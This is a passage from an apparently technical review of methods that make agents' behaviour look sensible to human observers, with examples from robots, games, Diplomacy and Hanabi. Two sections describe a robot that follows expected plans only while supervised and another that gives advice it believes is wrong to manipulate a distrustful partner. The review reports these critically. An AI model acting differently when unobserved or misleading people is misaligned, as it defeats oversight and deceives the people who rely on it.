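They also offer a faster, greedy search, which starts from the same policy and switches to actions that look better to the observer as long as the return doesn't fall below the floor. They say that it always ends on a policy in the Pareto set, but their proof doesn't account for the order of the switches. Suppose the agent makes two choices in a row, and doing what the observer prefers lowers the return by 1 point each time. The best return is 10 and the floor is 8.5, so the agent can do what the observer prefers only once. If switching the first choice adds 1 point in the observer's model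 and switching the second adds 10, the greedy search may switch the first and then be unable to switch the second. Switching only the second would have been better in the observer's model from both states. A developer who uses the greedy search should run it several times with the states in different orders.

The greedy search is much faster than the exact search. In one simulation, an agent walks past a cliff to reach a goal. It cannot slip, but the observer believes that it might. With 16 squares and four actions in each, there are about 4.3 billion possible policies. With δ = 0.9, the exact search examined about 149,000 of them in 90 minutes and found a Pareto set of three. The greedy search examined 19 and finished in about a second. The best route for the task ran along the edge, while the observer expected one as far from the cliff as possible. The method's routes lay between these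 two.

In a second simulation, the agent explores a cave containing two gold coins and a monster. Each coin earns 30 points, leaving the cave earns 100, and meeting the monster loses 100. The best policy for the task collected both coins while staying close to the monster. The observer, who thought the agent's movements were unreliable, expected it to keep away from the monster and leave with one coin. With δ = 0.9, the agent took a longer path that collected both coins at a safer distance. The exact search returned 197 policies, even though the researchers had grouped similar states to shorten the search. They had to add average distance from the monster as a criterion for choosing among the policies.

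Hanni and colleagues leave the choice of δ to the designer but suggest a way to estimate it. In the cliff world, the best route returns about 94 and the longest sensible detour about 90, so a floor of 90/94, or about 0.96, allows any sensible detour but rules out falling off. A proportional floor works only when returns are positive. If the best possible return is −10, 90% of it is −9, which no policy can reach. The designer should then set the floor a fixed number of points below the best return.

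A policy that counts as "safe" under this method can still risk an accident, because the method only requires a high enough expected return. In a test with a real robot, a person sitting at a table expected the robot to put a napkin next to her plate, but a vase of water was in the way. The most efficient plan was to put the napkin beside the vase, out of her reach. With δ = 0.85, the robot drove around to her side. With δ = 0.80, it moved the vase first, although its own model gave a 5% chance of knocking the vase over. If an accident is unacceptable regardless of the expected return, it needs a separate limit.

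### Safe Explicable Policy Search

*Safe Explicable Policy Search* (Hanni, Montaño and Zhang, 2025) adds such a limit and extends the approach to reinforcement learning, where the agent starts without a model of the task and may face too many states to search one by one. The agent maximises the surrogate reward u_H from Gong and Zhang's method, which measures how much an observer expects each action. Its task return must be at least d₀, and each safety cost, such as the number of collisions, must stay below its own limit.

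Hanni and colleagues explain why the weight in Gong and Zhang's method is hard to tune. The task reward and the observer's expectations are on different scales, so the weight has no obvious meaning. An agent can also make up for a poor task return by doing what the observer expects. A minimum return is easier to choose because it is in the same units as the task reward.

Hanni and colleagues train the agent with a version of Constrained Policy Optimization, an existing method that changes the policy in small steps. At each step, the program estimates how a small change would affect the objective and the constraints, then takes the best step that satisfies the constraints and keeps the new policy close to the old one. If the policy already breaks a constraint, the program ignores the objective until it has repaired the violation. They worked out the formula for two constraints, the return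 floor and one safety cost. Both constraints hold only on average, so a single episode can still break them.

The clearest test of the floor on task return is a simulation in which the agent must reach a goal without hitting moving obstacles. It can press two buttons on the way for extra points, but loses points for moving away from the goal. The observer expects it to press both. Without the floor, the agent pressed both buttons and earned a lower task return. With a minimum return of 0, it pressed only the nearer one. A third agent, trained on a weighted sum of the two objectives, also pressed only the nearer button but wandered on the way.

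Another simulation is less convincing. The observer doesn't know that some areas are hazardous and wrongly believes that certain boxes are fragile. The new method avoided both the boxes and the hazards. Agents without a safety constraint entered the hazards or pushed a box, which is unsurprising for the hazards because nothing in their training discouraged this. The paper also reports that the constrained agent beat the others on both the task return and the observer's expectations, even though one of the others maximised only the first and another only the second. A constrained agent can't do better than the true maximum of either, so those two had probably not finished learning, or the different training algorithm accounts for the gap. Each result is an average of only three runs.

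The researchers wrote the observers' expectations themselves in both the 2024 and 2025 experiments, and no participants judged the agents. The experiments are good evidence that a floor limits the loss of return, but they can't show that people find the resulting behaviour more sensible.

### Shaking, spinning and collisions

Game developers have a practical reason to set a floor on return, because agents that score well often move in ways that unsettle human players. In *Towards Human-Like RL*, Ho, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) tried to stop agents in 3D games from shaking and spinning, which are effective ways to search but which people rarely do. They measured shaking as the number of switches between left and right in the agent's last eight turning decisions, divided by seven, and spinning as the number of full turns on the spot. The agent minimises both while keeping at least 80% of the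 return that an unrestricted agent achieves.

To enforce the floor, the training program keeps adjusting the weight of the penalty:

λ = W × sigmoid((recent average return − floor) / h)

The sigmoid is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. W is the maximum weight, and h sets how gradually the weight changes. The penalty is close to zero while the agent is still learning and its return is far below the floor, and it grows once the agent plays well.

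This can make an agent alternate between behaviors. In the two-route example, suppose the floor is 9 and the maximum weight is 4. Whenever the robot's average return is above 9, λ is above 2 and the ordinary route is better. After a few ordinary trips, the average falls below 9, λ drops below 2, and the odd route is better again.

Ho and colleagues saw something similar in a game where the agent has to find a hidden platform. Once the agent was scoring well, the penalty grew and discouraged the movements it needed for searching, so its score fell. The score fluctuated and stayed below that of an unrestricted agent. The adjustable penalty worked much better in Banana Collector, where the agent gathers yellow bananas and avoids blue ones. The agent stopped spinning almost completely, shook much less, and scored only slightly below the unrestricted agent. An agent with a fixed penalty weight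 of 1 had clearly the lowest score. It hardly shook at all, but by the end of training it was spinning about as much as the unrestricted agent. The researchers attribute this to the penalty for shaking dominating its reward.

Eight people also played 80 games of Banana Collector so that the researchers could compare the agents' scores and movements with theirs, but these players did not judge the agents. All the agents, even the one with the fixed weight, scored higher than the people.

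No published experiment appears to have tested a penalty directly, by training an agent to avoid actions that people flag as mistakes and then having people work with it. Gong and Zhang came close when 11 people rated their simulated car, which lost reward for departing from what observers expected. *Navigates Like Me* (2023) describes an agent rewarded for moving through a video game in a more human way. When people tried to tell its behaviour from a person's, it was the only agent to meet the researchers' criterion for passing as human. But people also criticise other people's moves, so an agent that passes as human may still do things they see as mistakes. In both experiments, the participants watched the agent and did not depend on it.

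In racing games, contact with other cars is an obvious thing to penalise. Racing agents are usually compared with GT Sophy, Sony's agent for Gran Turismo. These agents learn from a weighted sum of reward terms. In *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024), the agent races against the clock, and its reward is progress along the track plus four other terms, each with its own weight.

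Human experts usually judge whether an agent drives fairly around other cars. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) instead measures how long an agent spends touching other cars and how long it spends off the track. An agent that exceeds the limits on these times goes to last place. The researchers set each limit at the highest value among five GT Sophy agents and acknowledge that this favours Sophy, which passes by definition.

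An agent that stays within a limit in one set of races may exceed it in the next. In *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025), the developers chose a version of their agent that had spent less time in collisions than the worst human performance they had seen. On the Sarthe track, it did better than most of a human champion's attempts but spent more time in contact with other cars than the champion did. These comparisons don't show how much a collision penalty slows the agent. To find out, a developer would have to train the same agent with and without the penalty.

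### Trust as part of the agent's model

Penalties and floors treat an objection as equally serious every time, but people's reactions depend on what they have already seen. For example, a supervisor who trusts a robot may not be watching when it does something odd.

*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2021) includes trust in the agent's decisions. A robot does a series of tasks for a supervisor, whose trust is at one of four levels. For each task, the robot chooses either the plan the supervisor expects or the most efficient plan. An expected plan raises trust by one level. An unexpected plan also raises it if the supervisor isn't watching, because the supervisor sees only that the robot finished the job. If the supervisor is watching, an unexpected plan may lower trust by one level, and the supervisor may stop the robot before it finishes. The supervisor watches less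 often as trust rises.

A standard planning method then finds the choice at each trust level that minimizes long-run cost. It needs no separate penalty for perceived mistakes, because the supervisor's reactions already add to that cost. With most settings the researchers tried, the robot followed the expected plan at the two lower trust levels and the lowest-cost plan at the two higher ones. In a simulated Mars mission, where the supervisor didn't know that the rover could carry several samples at once, the long-run cost was 179 starting from the lowest trust level, compared with 416 for a rover that always did what the supervisor expected.

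In the two-route example, suppose a supervisor who sees the odd route stops the robot, which then earns nothing. If the supervisor watches a fraction w of the trips, the odd route earns an average of 10(1 − w). This is more than the ordinary route's 8 only when the supervisor watches less than 20% of the time. The robot should therefore take the ordinary route until trust is high, and then switch. The true threshold is lower than 20%, because this calculation leaves out the trust the robot loses when the supervisor catches it.

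Zahedi and colleagues tested their method with 79 people, nearly all of them students, who each supervised a simulated robot for ten rounds. In each round, participants could watch the robot or earn extra points by labelling images, but they lost points if the robot failed. The participants' map differed from the robot's, so the robot's optimal plans looked wrong or impossible to them. The researchers excluded people who watched in three rounds or fewer. By the last round, average trust on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.74 with the trust-aware robot, 0.55 with one that chose between the two plans at random, and 0.39 with one that always took the optimal plan.

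The trust-aware robot also had a much lower average total cost than one that always did what people expected (156 compared with 3,170, including the time people spent watching). But most of that gap comes from one of the four tasks, which the robot faced only at the highest level of trust. In that task, the expected plan had a cost of 500, compared with 19 for the lowest-cost plan, and a robot that always followed expectations kept incurring the 500 once it had earned people's trust. In the other three tasks, the expected plans had costs of 8, 12 and 17, compared with 6, 6 and 8. The published statistics are also inconsistent, because the averages and standard deviations imply a t-value of about 3 or 4, while the paper reports 9.63. The trust-aware robot probably did have a lower total cost, but the experiment is little help in estimating how large the reduction would be elsewhere.

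Trust did not grow significantly faster with the robot that always followed expectations than with the trust-aware one (p = 0.149). The researchers take this as a sign that their method builds trust about as well, but the study had so few participants that the test could easily have missed a real difference.

The researchers estimated from the other three groups that participants watched 72% of the time at the lowest level of trust and still watched 23% of the time at the highest. With watching at 23%, the odd route in the example would be worth 7.7, slightly less than the ordinary one.

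A more serious objection to this approach is that the robot does what people expect while they are watching and something else when they are not. Zahedi and colleagues assume that the robot's model of the task is correct, in which case its unexpected plans do no harm. For designers who aren't sure the model is correct, they suggest adding a large penalty for failures that happen while nobody is watching, so that the robot doesn't build more trust than it deserves. This penalty helps only with failures that the designer has thought of. People's objections could reveal others, but they don't see the plans they would object to most, because a trust-aware robot carries those out when nobody is watching.

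### Rewarding the agent for earning trust

An agent that models trust may also learn to mislead people. Guo and colleagues simulated a robot that enters a building first and tells its human partner whether to put on heavy protective gear. In their model, trust is the probability that the person follows the advice, and a person who doesn't follow it does the opposite.

Suppose the robot thinks there is a 6% chance of danger. With the paper's figures for injury and lost time, the expected loss is about 12 if the person goes in without the gear and 51 if they wear it. If trust is 0.3, the person will probably do the opposite of what the robot advises, so the expected loss is about 39 if the robot honestly advises leaving the gear off and about 24 if it advises wearing it. A robot that maximises only the task return therefore gives advice it believes is wrong, and when that advice turns out to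 be wrong, trust falls further.

To prevent this, Guo and colleagues give the robot an extra reward for trust. They use potential-based shaping, which would normally leave the best policy unchanged. But their mission ends after N buildings, and they don't set the final potential to zero. The extra rewards then add up to

γᴺΦ(final state) − Φ(first state)

The first term depends on what the robot does, so it works as a bonus for finishing with high trust. In the two-route example, if the final potential were 3 after the ordinary route and 0 after the odd one, the ordinary route's total would rise to 11 and the robot would switch to it.

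The size of the bonus also limits the loss, by the same reasoning as for the penalty. The robot can't give up more task return than it gains in discounted final potential. In the example, it gives up 2 points for a bonus of 3. Guo and colleagues made the potential rise with the number of correct recommendations and scaled it so that the loss can't exceed an amount ε that the designer chooses. With ε = 0, the robot gave misleading advice whenever trust was below about one half. It was honest in more situations with ε = 30, and in most situations with ε = 300.

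The bound is useful because it holds whatever the person does, as long as the model describes the person correctly. But the model is doubtful, because someone who doesn't trust a robot is more likely to ignore its advice than to do the opposite. If they ignore it, the robot gains nothing by lying. Guo and colleagues did not test their robot with people.

The method can also steer trust towards a chosen level instead of maximizing it. This would suit a robot that is often wrong, because a partner who always believed it would put on the gear when there was no danger and go without it when there was danger.

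## Keeping the agent close to human play

Penalties and floors need a model of what observers object to or expect, but developers can do without one in two ways. If they have records of people doing the task, they can train a model of human behaviour, called an *anchor policy*, and lower the agent's reward when it departs from that model. They can also change how they train the agent so that it doesn't develop signals that only its own copies can interpret.

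### The charge for unusual actions

Developers usually build the anchor by *behavioural cloning*. They train a network to predict which action a person took in each recorded situation, and its output τ(a) is the probability that a person would choose action a. The agent then looks for the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a)Q(a) − λ KL(π ‖ τ), where KL(π ‖ τ) = Σ π(a) log[π(a)/τ(a)]

Gong and Zhang's objective has the same form, but it compares the agent's behavior with what observers expect of it, which developers have to learn by asking people. An anchor compares the agent's behavior with how people themselves play, and millions of records of human play already exist for popular games.

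The best policy follows from a substitution. Define

π*(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z

where Z is the sum of τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) over all actions, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Q(a) = λ[log π*(a) − log τ(a) + log Z]

When this replaces Q(a) in the objective, the log τ(a) terms cancel and leave

λ log Z − λ KL(π ‖ π*)

The agent can't change the first term. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*. The best policy is therefore

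π(a) ∝ τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ)

If people chose every action equally often, this would be the formula for the noisily rational observer, with β = 1/λ.

Suppose people play one move 1 time in 10,000, the figure Google gave for move 37, and another 1 time in 5. The common move is 2,000 times as likely under the anchor, so the agent prefers the rare one only if

Q(rare) − Q(common) > λ ln 2000 ≈ 7.6λ

If Q is the probability of winning, the rare move has to add more than 7.6 percentage points when λ = 0.01 and more than 38 when λ = 0.05. The table shows how often an agent choosing between these two moves would play the rare one.

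| Advantage of the rare move | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 7% | 0.1% |
| 10 points | 92% | 0.4% |
| 40 points | over 99.9% | 60% |

With λ = 0.05, if the common move wins half the time, the rare one has to win more than 88% of the time for the agent to prefer it. Very few moves in a close game between strong players make that much difference, so an agent with this setting would almost never play a move like move 37.

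The charge also limits how much the agent can lose, by the same reasoning as for a penalty. The agent's expected value can fall below that of the task-optimal action a* by at most λ ln(1/τ(a*)), the charge for always taking a*. If people play the best move 1 time in 10,000, the limit is 9.2 points with λ = 0.01 and 46 points with λ = 0.05. This limit applies to each decision separately, so losses can add up over a whole game.

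A developer can choose λ by working backwards from the gain that should justify a rare action. For the agent to accept an action that the anchor rates 2,000 times less likely than the alternative whenever it adds at least 2 points, λ should be about 0.02/7.6, or 0.0026. The anchor's estimates for very rare actions are bound to be rough, but a tenfold error moves the threshold by only 2.3λ. An estimate of exactly zero is more serious, because the agent will then never take the action, however good it is.

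### Chess and Go

In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) found that an agent could become stronger and play more like a human at the same time, even though a penalty for departing from human play would seem to make it weaker.

For chess they started from Maia, a family of programs that McIlroy-Young and colleagues had built in 2020 to imitate people. Each version learned from roughly 10 million games on the public server Lichess, played by people within one 100-point band of ratings. On its own, Maia doesn't look ahead. Jacob and colleagues added a search like AlphaGo's, with a setting that controls how strongly the search favours the moves Maia expects. (This kind of search measures the divergence in the opposite direction, so its policy resembles the formula above without matching it exactly.)

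The search improved Maia's predictions of people's moves. The share it predicted correctly rose from 53.2% to 54.3% for players rated about 1900, and from 51.1% to 51.3% for players rated about 1100. In Go, a program that imitated professionals improved from 57.8% to 58.5%. These gains are small, but the same searches made the programs much stronger. With some settings, they won over 90% of games against the versions without search while still predicting human moves better.

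Jacob and colleagues suggest that good players plan ahead, so a model that also plans resembles them more closely. Their results support this, since search helped more with stronger players. When the anchor was too weak, however, predictions became less accurate than Maia's, and accuracy for 1100-rated players fell to 47.4%. The best setting for these players kept the program closer to Maia than the best setting for 1900-rated players did. A developer should therefore tune the anchor's strength to the skill of the people who will work with the agent.

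### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a better test than chess or Go because its players need one another's help. In chess and Go, an opponent's confusion doesn't hurt the agent. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and move simultaneously. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they can only show that they're willing to cooperate through their moves. The score used here is a player's share of the total, so the average across players is 1/7, or 14.3%.

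Jacob and colleagues tested their method, piKL, against six copies of a program that imitates people. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as well as the imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% more than similar searches without an anchor and also predicted human moves better than they did. A weak anchor raised the score, probably because the agent also has to predict the other players' moves during its search, and anchoring makes those predictions more accurate when the players are human-like.

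*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) trains an agent, Diplodocus, by self-play with a penalty for departing from human play. Diplodocus treats the other players as a mixture of types, some of which stay closer to human habits than others. Agents trained without a penalty moved away from human play, even one that began by imitating people, so starting from human games isn't enough to make the habits last.

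The researchers ran 200 games, each with one agent and six people drawn from 62 participants. Players knew that one of the seven was an agent but not which one. The average scores were as follows.

| Agent | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger charge | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker charge for some player types | 26% |
| BRBot | Trained to beat an imitator of people | 23% |
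| DORA | Self-play without human games | 13% |

The standard errors are 3 or 4 points, so the tournament doesn't show that Diplodocus beats BRBot. Its lead over DORA is much clearer. Three expert players also reviewed the agents' games without knowing which agent was which. All three chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and a version of it as the one they would most like to cooperate with. This is a very small sample, but no other experiment in this group includes judgements of how an anchored agent plays, rather than just its results.

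After the first turn, Diplodocus chose its own moves with λ = 0.0001. At that setting, a move that people play 2,000 times less often than another needs an advantage of less than a tenth of a percentage point to make up for that difference. The anchor must therefore have worked mainly through training, which shaped how Diplodocus valued positions, what it expected other players to do and which moves it considered.

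### Hanabi with a model of the partner

The simplest use of a human model is to train the agent with it as a partner. Carroll and colleagues did this in Overcooked in 2019 and found that agents trained by self-play did badly with people. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, warn that an agent trained with a human model may discover odd actions that happen to make the model play slightly better. A person who sees these actions may become confused, or quit because the partner seems to make no sense.

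Their Hanabi agent, piKL3, uses an anchor to prevent this. They built it in three steps:

1. They trained a clone on about 235,000 games from the website BoardGameArena. They then had it search ahead with several strengths of charge and trained a new model on the resulting games, so that it could imitate partners from average to exceptional.
2. They trained the agent with this model as its partner. At each step the agent took the action with the highest Q(a) + λ log τ(a), where τ is the original clone and λ = 0.1. A move that people make 2,000 times less often than another has to add 0.76 points to a score out of 25, so the anchor mostly settles close decisions.
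3. During real games, they added a search that uses the trained agent's own policy as the anchor, with λ = 2. An action that the policy considers ten times less likely has to add 4.6 points. The search therefore leaves most choices alone and steps in when the agent is about to make a severe mistake in an unfamiliar position.

An agent trained alongside the plain clone, without a penalty for departing from human play, averaged 23.2 with the clone but only 16.7 with 56 people of varied skill. With the same people, piKL3 averaged 17.2 and human experts averaged 14.5, counting a game as zero if the team lost all three lives. The difference between the two agents was not significant.

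In a second experiment, experts played repeatedly with both agents. They averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with the other agent, and reached a perfect score in 31.9% of games with piKL3 compared with 22.5%. Neither difference quite reached the usual 5% significance threshold (p = 0.097 and p = 0.058). The results are suggestive evidence that the extra anchoring improves scores, but Hu and colleagues did not ask people which moves looked like mistakes.

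An anchor also keeps the agent's play close to that of the people in its data, who may not be its eventual partners. The 14 self-described experts among the 56 people averaged 23.1 with other experts and 19.3 with piKL3. Hu and colleagues think the gap is partly because experts follow well-known sets of conventions and tend to play on other websites.

### Signals that only copies understand

Self-play agents often look foolish because they have developed a private code. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of Hanabi agents that use the hint "blue" to tell a partner to play the leftmost card.

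Suppose such an agent plays with a person who holds a playable white 1 on the left and a blue 4 that the team can't use yet. The agent hints blue, and the person sees it spend a token on a useless card. Later the person hints blue to protect the agent's blue 5. The agent plays its leftmost card without knowing what it is and loses a life. Both actions would have been excellent if the agent had been playing with a copy of itself.

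Nothing in the rules connects blue with the leftmost card. If agents use the five colours to stand for the five positions in a hand, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible codes, ignoring the rule that a hint must match at least one card. They all work equally well, so chance in training determines which one a pair of agents adopts. On average, two agents with randomly chosen codes would agree on one of the five colours.

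Developers can detect private codes by testing an agent with separately trained partners, a method called *cross-play*. The Hanabi agents in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI* (2022) averaged 23.97 points with copies of themselves but 6.26 in cross-play.

### Other-Play

Other-Play, the method behind one of the agents in Siu and colleagues' experiments, makes some of these codes useless during training. The developer first lists the game's symmetries, which are changes that leave the game essentially the same, such as swapping one colour for another in Hanabi. The training program then relabels the colours at random for one of the partners. When the agent hints blue, its partner may see a hint of red, so a rule that blue means "leftmost" no longer helps. The agent has to find signals that work under every relabelling.

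The numbers in Hanabi are not interchangeable, because a 1 has to be played before a 2. Agents trained with Other-Play could therefore still agree that a hint of "5" means "discard your oldest card". *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) points out that the method doesn't prevent every arbitrary convention and that the developer has to know the symmetries in advance. The remaining conventions may be one reason people disliked the Other-Play agent even when they scored well with it.

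### Off-belief learning

Hu and colleagues' own method changes what an agent infers from its partner's past actions. It works as follows:

1. Choose a fixed policy π₀. At level 1, this policy picks its actions at random.
2. In each position, calculate how likely each arrangement of hidden cards would be if π₀ had taken every past action.
3. Estimate the value of each possible action, assuming that everyone follows the new policy π₁ from now on.
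4. Shift π₁ towards the actions with the highest estimates, and repeat until it settles.

The value in the third step is

Q(a) = average over hidden cards of [reward for a + value of continuing with π₁]

with the hidden cards drawn from the probabilities in the second step.

Suppose a partner reveals that a card is green. If both players hint only at playable cards, the player who receives the hint can conclude that the green card is playable. A level 1 agent concludes only that the card is green, because it interprets the hint as if a partner acting at random had given it. It still learns to give useful hints, because the third step assumes that its partner will act sensibly on the hints' literal content.

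Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given π₀ and a given amount of randomness in the agent's choices, the method has only one solution. Separate training runs should therefore arrive at the same policy, without developing private conventions.

A level 2 agent goes through the same steps with the level 1 policy as π₀. It assumes that partners gave their past hints for the reasons a level 1 agent would have. Suppose a card has a 3 in 8 chance of being playable given only the literal information, and level 1 agents point to playable cards four times as often as to others (an invented figure). The odds rise from 3:5 to 12:5, so the level 2 agent gives the card a 71% chance of being playable. A level 3 agent reasons about level 2 in the same way, and so on.

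### Scores and ratings

Hu and colleagues' level 1 agents averaged 20.92 points without any conventions. Siu and colleagues later measured agents at several levels and compared them with other agents.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With a separately trained version | With other kinds of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 1 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 12.5 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.3 | 14.8 |
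| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 |
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 22.0 | 16.1 |

Level 4, one of the off-belief agents that people rated highly, also had the highest score when playing with copies of itself, so an agent that people like to work with need not score lower. Inferring nothing from a partner's choices did lower the score, since level 1, which plays this way, scored almost 3 points less than level 4.

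Other-Play and Any-Play did best with unfamiliar programs (last column), but people preferred the off-belief agents, which did worse. Cross-play with a mixed group of programs would therefore have misled a developer who used it to predict people's opinions. Across all the agents except RandomBot, Siu and colleagues found almost no correlation between this cross-play score and the teamwork rating (0.047).

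Off-belief agents have also done badly with people. In 2021 the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory held an internal contest in which 21 people each played two games with each of seven Hanabi agents. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes the winner, Cyclone, which averaged 16.5 points. The entry that Kantack identifies as "off-belief" finished 4 points behind.

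Cyclone's success came from a model of one person. The program scores each action on 12 factors, such as the chance of playing a playable card. Kantack first adjusted the weights to match 376 of his own decisions, and the program reproduced 64.2% of them. He then tuned a second version to score well with this imitation as its partner. The contest gave each agent only 42 games, and Kantack is reporting on his own entry. The contest also measured scores, while Siu and colleagues measured opinions, so both results can be true. Even so, removing private conventions may not be enough to make an agent a good partner.

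### Plays that look reckless

A level 1 agent will also pass up some good plays, because it takes hints literally. Fukushima and colleagues measure how much this matters with the *convention gap*, which uses the literal probabilities of failure described earlier:

convention gap = average literal probability of failure − actual rate of failure

The gap provably approaches zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, players use only what happens in the game, and partners' choices convey nothing beyond their literal content. If the first two conditions hold and the gap persists, partners' choices carried extra information, but the gap doesn't measure how much.

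The gap was 26.2 percentage points when people played with each other and −0.6 when simple rule-based agents did. The human pairs were right to take risks that look excessive on literal information, because the cards they chose failed 5.3% of the time, while the card with the lowest literal probability of failure would have failed 15.6% of the time on the same turns. Penalising an agent for every play that is risky on literal information would therefore push it towards worse choices with partners like these.

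The most extreme cases involve cards that no hint had pointed to, which made up only 5% of plays between people. Based on literal information alone, these plays should have failed 68.5% of the time, but they failed 22.3% of the time. When people made such plays with AI partners, the expected failure rate was 72.2% and the actual rate was 84.3%. Some of these people may have read a meaning into the agent's behaviour that wasn't there.

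Fukushima and colleagues also ran the off-belief agents.

| Level | Literal probability of failure | Actual failure rate | Convention gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
| 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.9 |
| 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.9 |
| 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |

Higher levels chose plays that looked about three times as risky as level 1's but failed less than half as often. An observer who reads hints literally would think level 1 careful and level 5 reckless, although level 5 plays better with copies of itself. These games were between agents, so they don't show that people would understand level 5's risks. A developer has to match the agent's level of inference to its partners. A literal agent may seem sensible to novices, but experts may think it is slow to understand what their hints imply.

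Pairing agents of different levels introduces new errors. In one set of games with a level 5 partner, level 1 agents' plays of unhinted cards failed 19.5 percentage points more often than the literal information predicted. The partner's decision not to hint at a card was probably a warning, which the level 1 agents ignored.

### Getting by with less human data

The choice between these methods often depends on what data a developer has. Hu, Wu and colleagues say piKL3's main limitation is that it needs large amounts of human play. Cyclone needed only 376 decisions, but Kantack had already chosen the 12 factors by hand, in consultation with intermediate players.

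Recent projects have tried to make human habits easier to use. According to Fukushima and colleagues, Dizdarević and colleagues (2025) built stand-ins for human players from games on hanab.live, and Bredell and colleagues (2025) added human-style conventions to the actions available to a learning agent. Other researchers train with varied simulated partners and use no human games. Sheng and Paleja (2026), in *Beyond Partner Diversity*, argue that collecting human data for every task, partner and size of team costs too much. They first train a pool of simulated teams, with a reward of

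−log(average probability of the action across the pool)

Sheng and Paleja's reward is large for unusual actions, whereas an anchor favours common ones by adding λ log τ(a) to an action's value. The two aims are compatible because Sheng and Paleja want variety in the *practice partners*, so that the final agent learns to handle many styles. They also reward actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. When they rewarded handovers directly instead, agents could pass items back and forth without making progress.

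Sheng and Paleja report that their method led to better team performance than competing methods, including in a study where 30 participants played Overcooked in teams of two people and one agent. But an agent that copes with many styles of play may still play in a way that people find hard to read. In tests by Biswas and colleagues, four agents that other developers had designed for unfamiliar partners did far worse with people than with models of people.

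### What an anchor gets wrong

Human games contain errors, and anchoring an agent to human play pulls it toward the common ones. Suppose people make a certain mistake 1 time in 5 and find the right move 1 time in 50. The agent prefers the right move only if its win probability is higher by more than λ ln 10, or about 2.3λ. With λ = 0.05, the agent will keep making any such mistake that lowers its win probability by less than 11.5 points.

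The clone also makes errors of its own. Jacob and colleagues note that the strongest Maia model is clearly weaker than the people it imitates, except in very fast games. A network that predicts moves without looking ahead misses some of the planning behind them. Adding search makes up for part of this weakness, as the chess results show, but the developer then depends on the search's value estimates.

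Training with a model of human play also doesn't guarantee that people will accept the agent's actions. Experienced Hanabi players try not to discard a 5, because each colour has only one. Cyclone learned in training to give up on 5s that the team would probably never reach. Once the deck is down to 29 cards, it freely discards the 5 of any colour whose stack is still empty. This lowers the highest score the team can reach but raises the average. A partner hoping for a perfect game might well call it a blunder. Kantack's training rewarded points scored with a human model, which had no way to signal that a person would object to a move.

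The hardest problem is that anchoring depends on how rare an action is and on its estimated value, which may be wrong. If the agent calculates that a move people play 1 time in 10,000 is 5 points better than the usual one, it may have found something people have missed, or it may have overestimated the move because its model of the partner is wrong. With λ = 0.01, the agent will usually avoid the move in both cases. This is a sensible precaution when the partner model is poor, but it gives up a better move when the model is good.

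To tell the two cases apart, a developer can run the agent with and without the penalty on the same positions and list those where its choices differ, starting with the largest estimated gains. The developer can then check whether each gain is real by running longer simulations with a partner that behaves like a person. If the gain holds up, the developer can lower λ for that kind of position. If it disappears, the penalty has prevented a real mistake.

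## Making the purpose of an action visible

An ordinary action can look like a mistake to someone who has guessed the wrong goal. Suppose a robot and a person are clearing a table, and the robot reaches for a plate next to a glass. The person thinks the robot is reaching for the glass, sees that its gripper is open too wide, and snatches the glass away. The robot could have avoided this by approaching the plate from the side away from the glass, which would have made its goal clear from the start.

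In the terms of the first section, that approach would have been legible. (When researchers call a language model's written solution legible, they mean that it is easy to check, which is a separate matter.)

### Guessing the goal from the motion

Dragan and colleagues describe an observer who has a list of possible goals and asks which of them best explains the motion so far. The observer assumes that the agent prefers cheap paths, where the cost might be distance, time or energy. Let S be the starting point, Q the agent's current position, and C*(Q,G) the cost of the cheapest path from Q to goal G. The probability of the path so far, if the agent is heading for G, is roughly proportional to

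exp(−C(path so far) − C*(Q,G)) / exp(−C*(S,G))

This compares a trip that begins with the observed path with the cheapest possible trip to G. The more the agent has wasted on the way to G, the smaller the result. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal. The cost of the path so far is the same for every goal, so it cancels, leaving

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) exp(C*(S,G) − C*(Q,G))

P(G) is the probability the observer gave to G beforehand. The difference in the exponent is the agent's progress towards G, so the observer only has to compare how much closer the agent has come to each goal. This is the same noisily rational observer as before, now inferring goals from actions.

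Suppose the friend crossing a park in the first section starts with the bakery 40 metres straight ahead of her and the post office 6 metres to the right of the bakery. The stranger on the bench initially thinks she is equally likely to be going to either, and each metre counts as 1. After walking 20 metres straight ahead, she is 20 metres closer to the bakery and 19.57 metres closer to the post office, so the stranger gives the bakery a probability of only 61%. If she instead walks to a point 10 metres to the left of that one, she is 17.64 metres closer to the bakery but only 14.84 metres closer to the post office, and the probability is 94%.

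The table compares three routes. Each detour goes straight to a point on the halfway line, then straight to the bakery.

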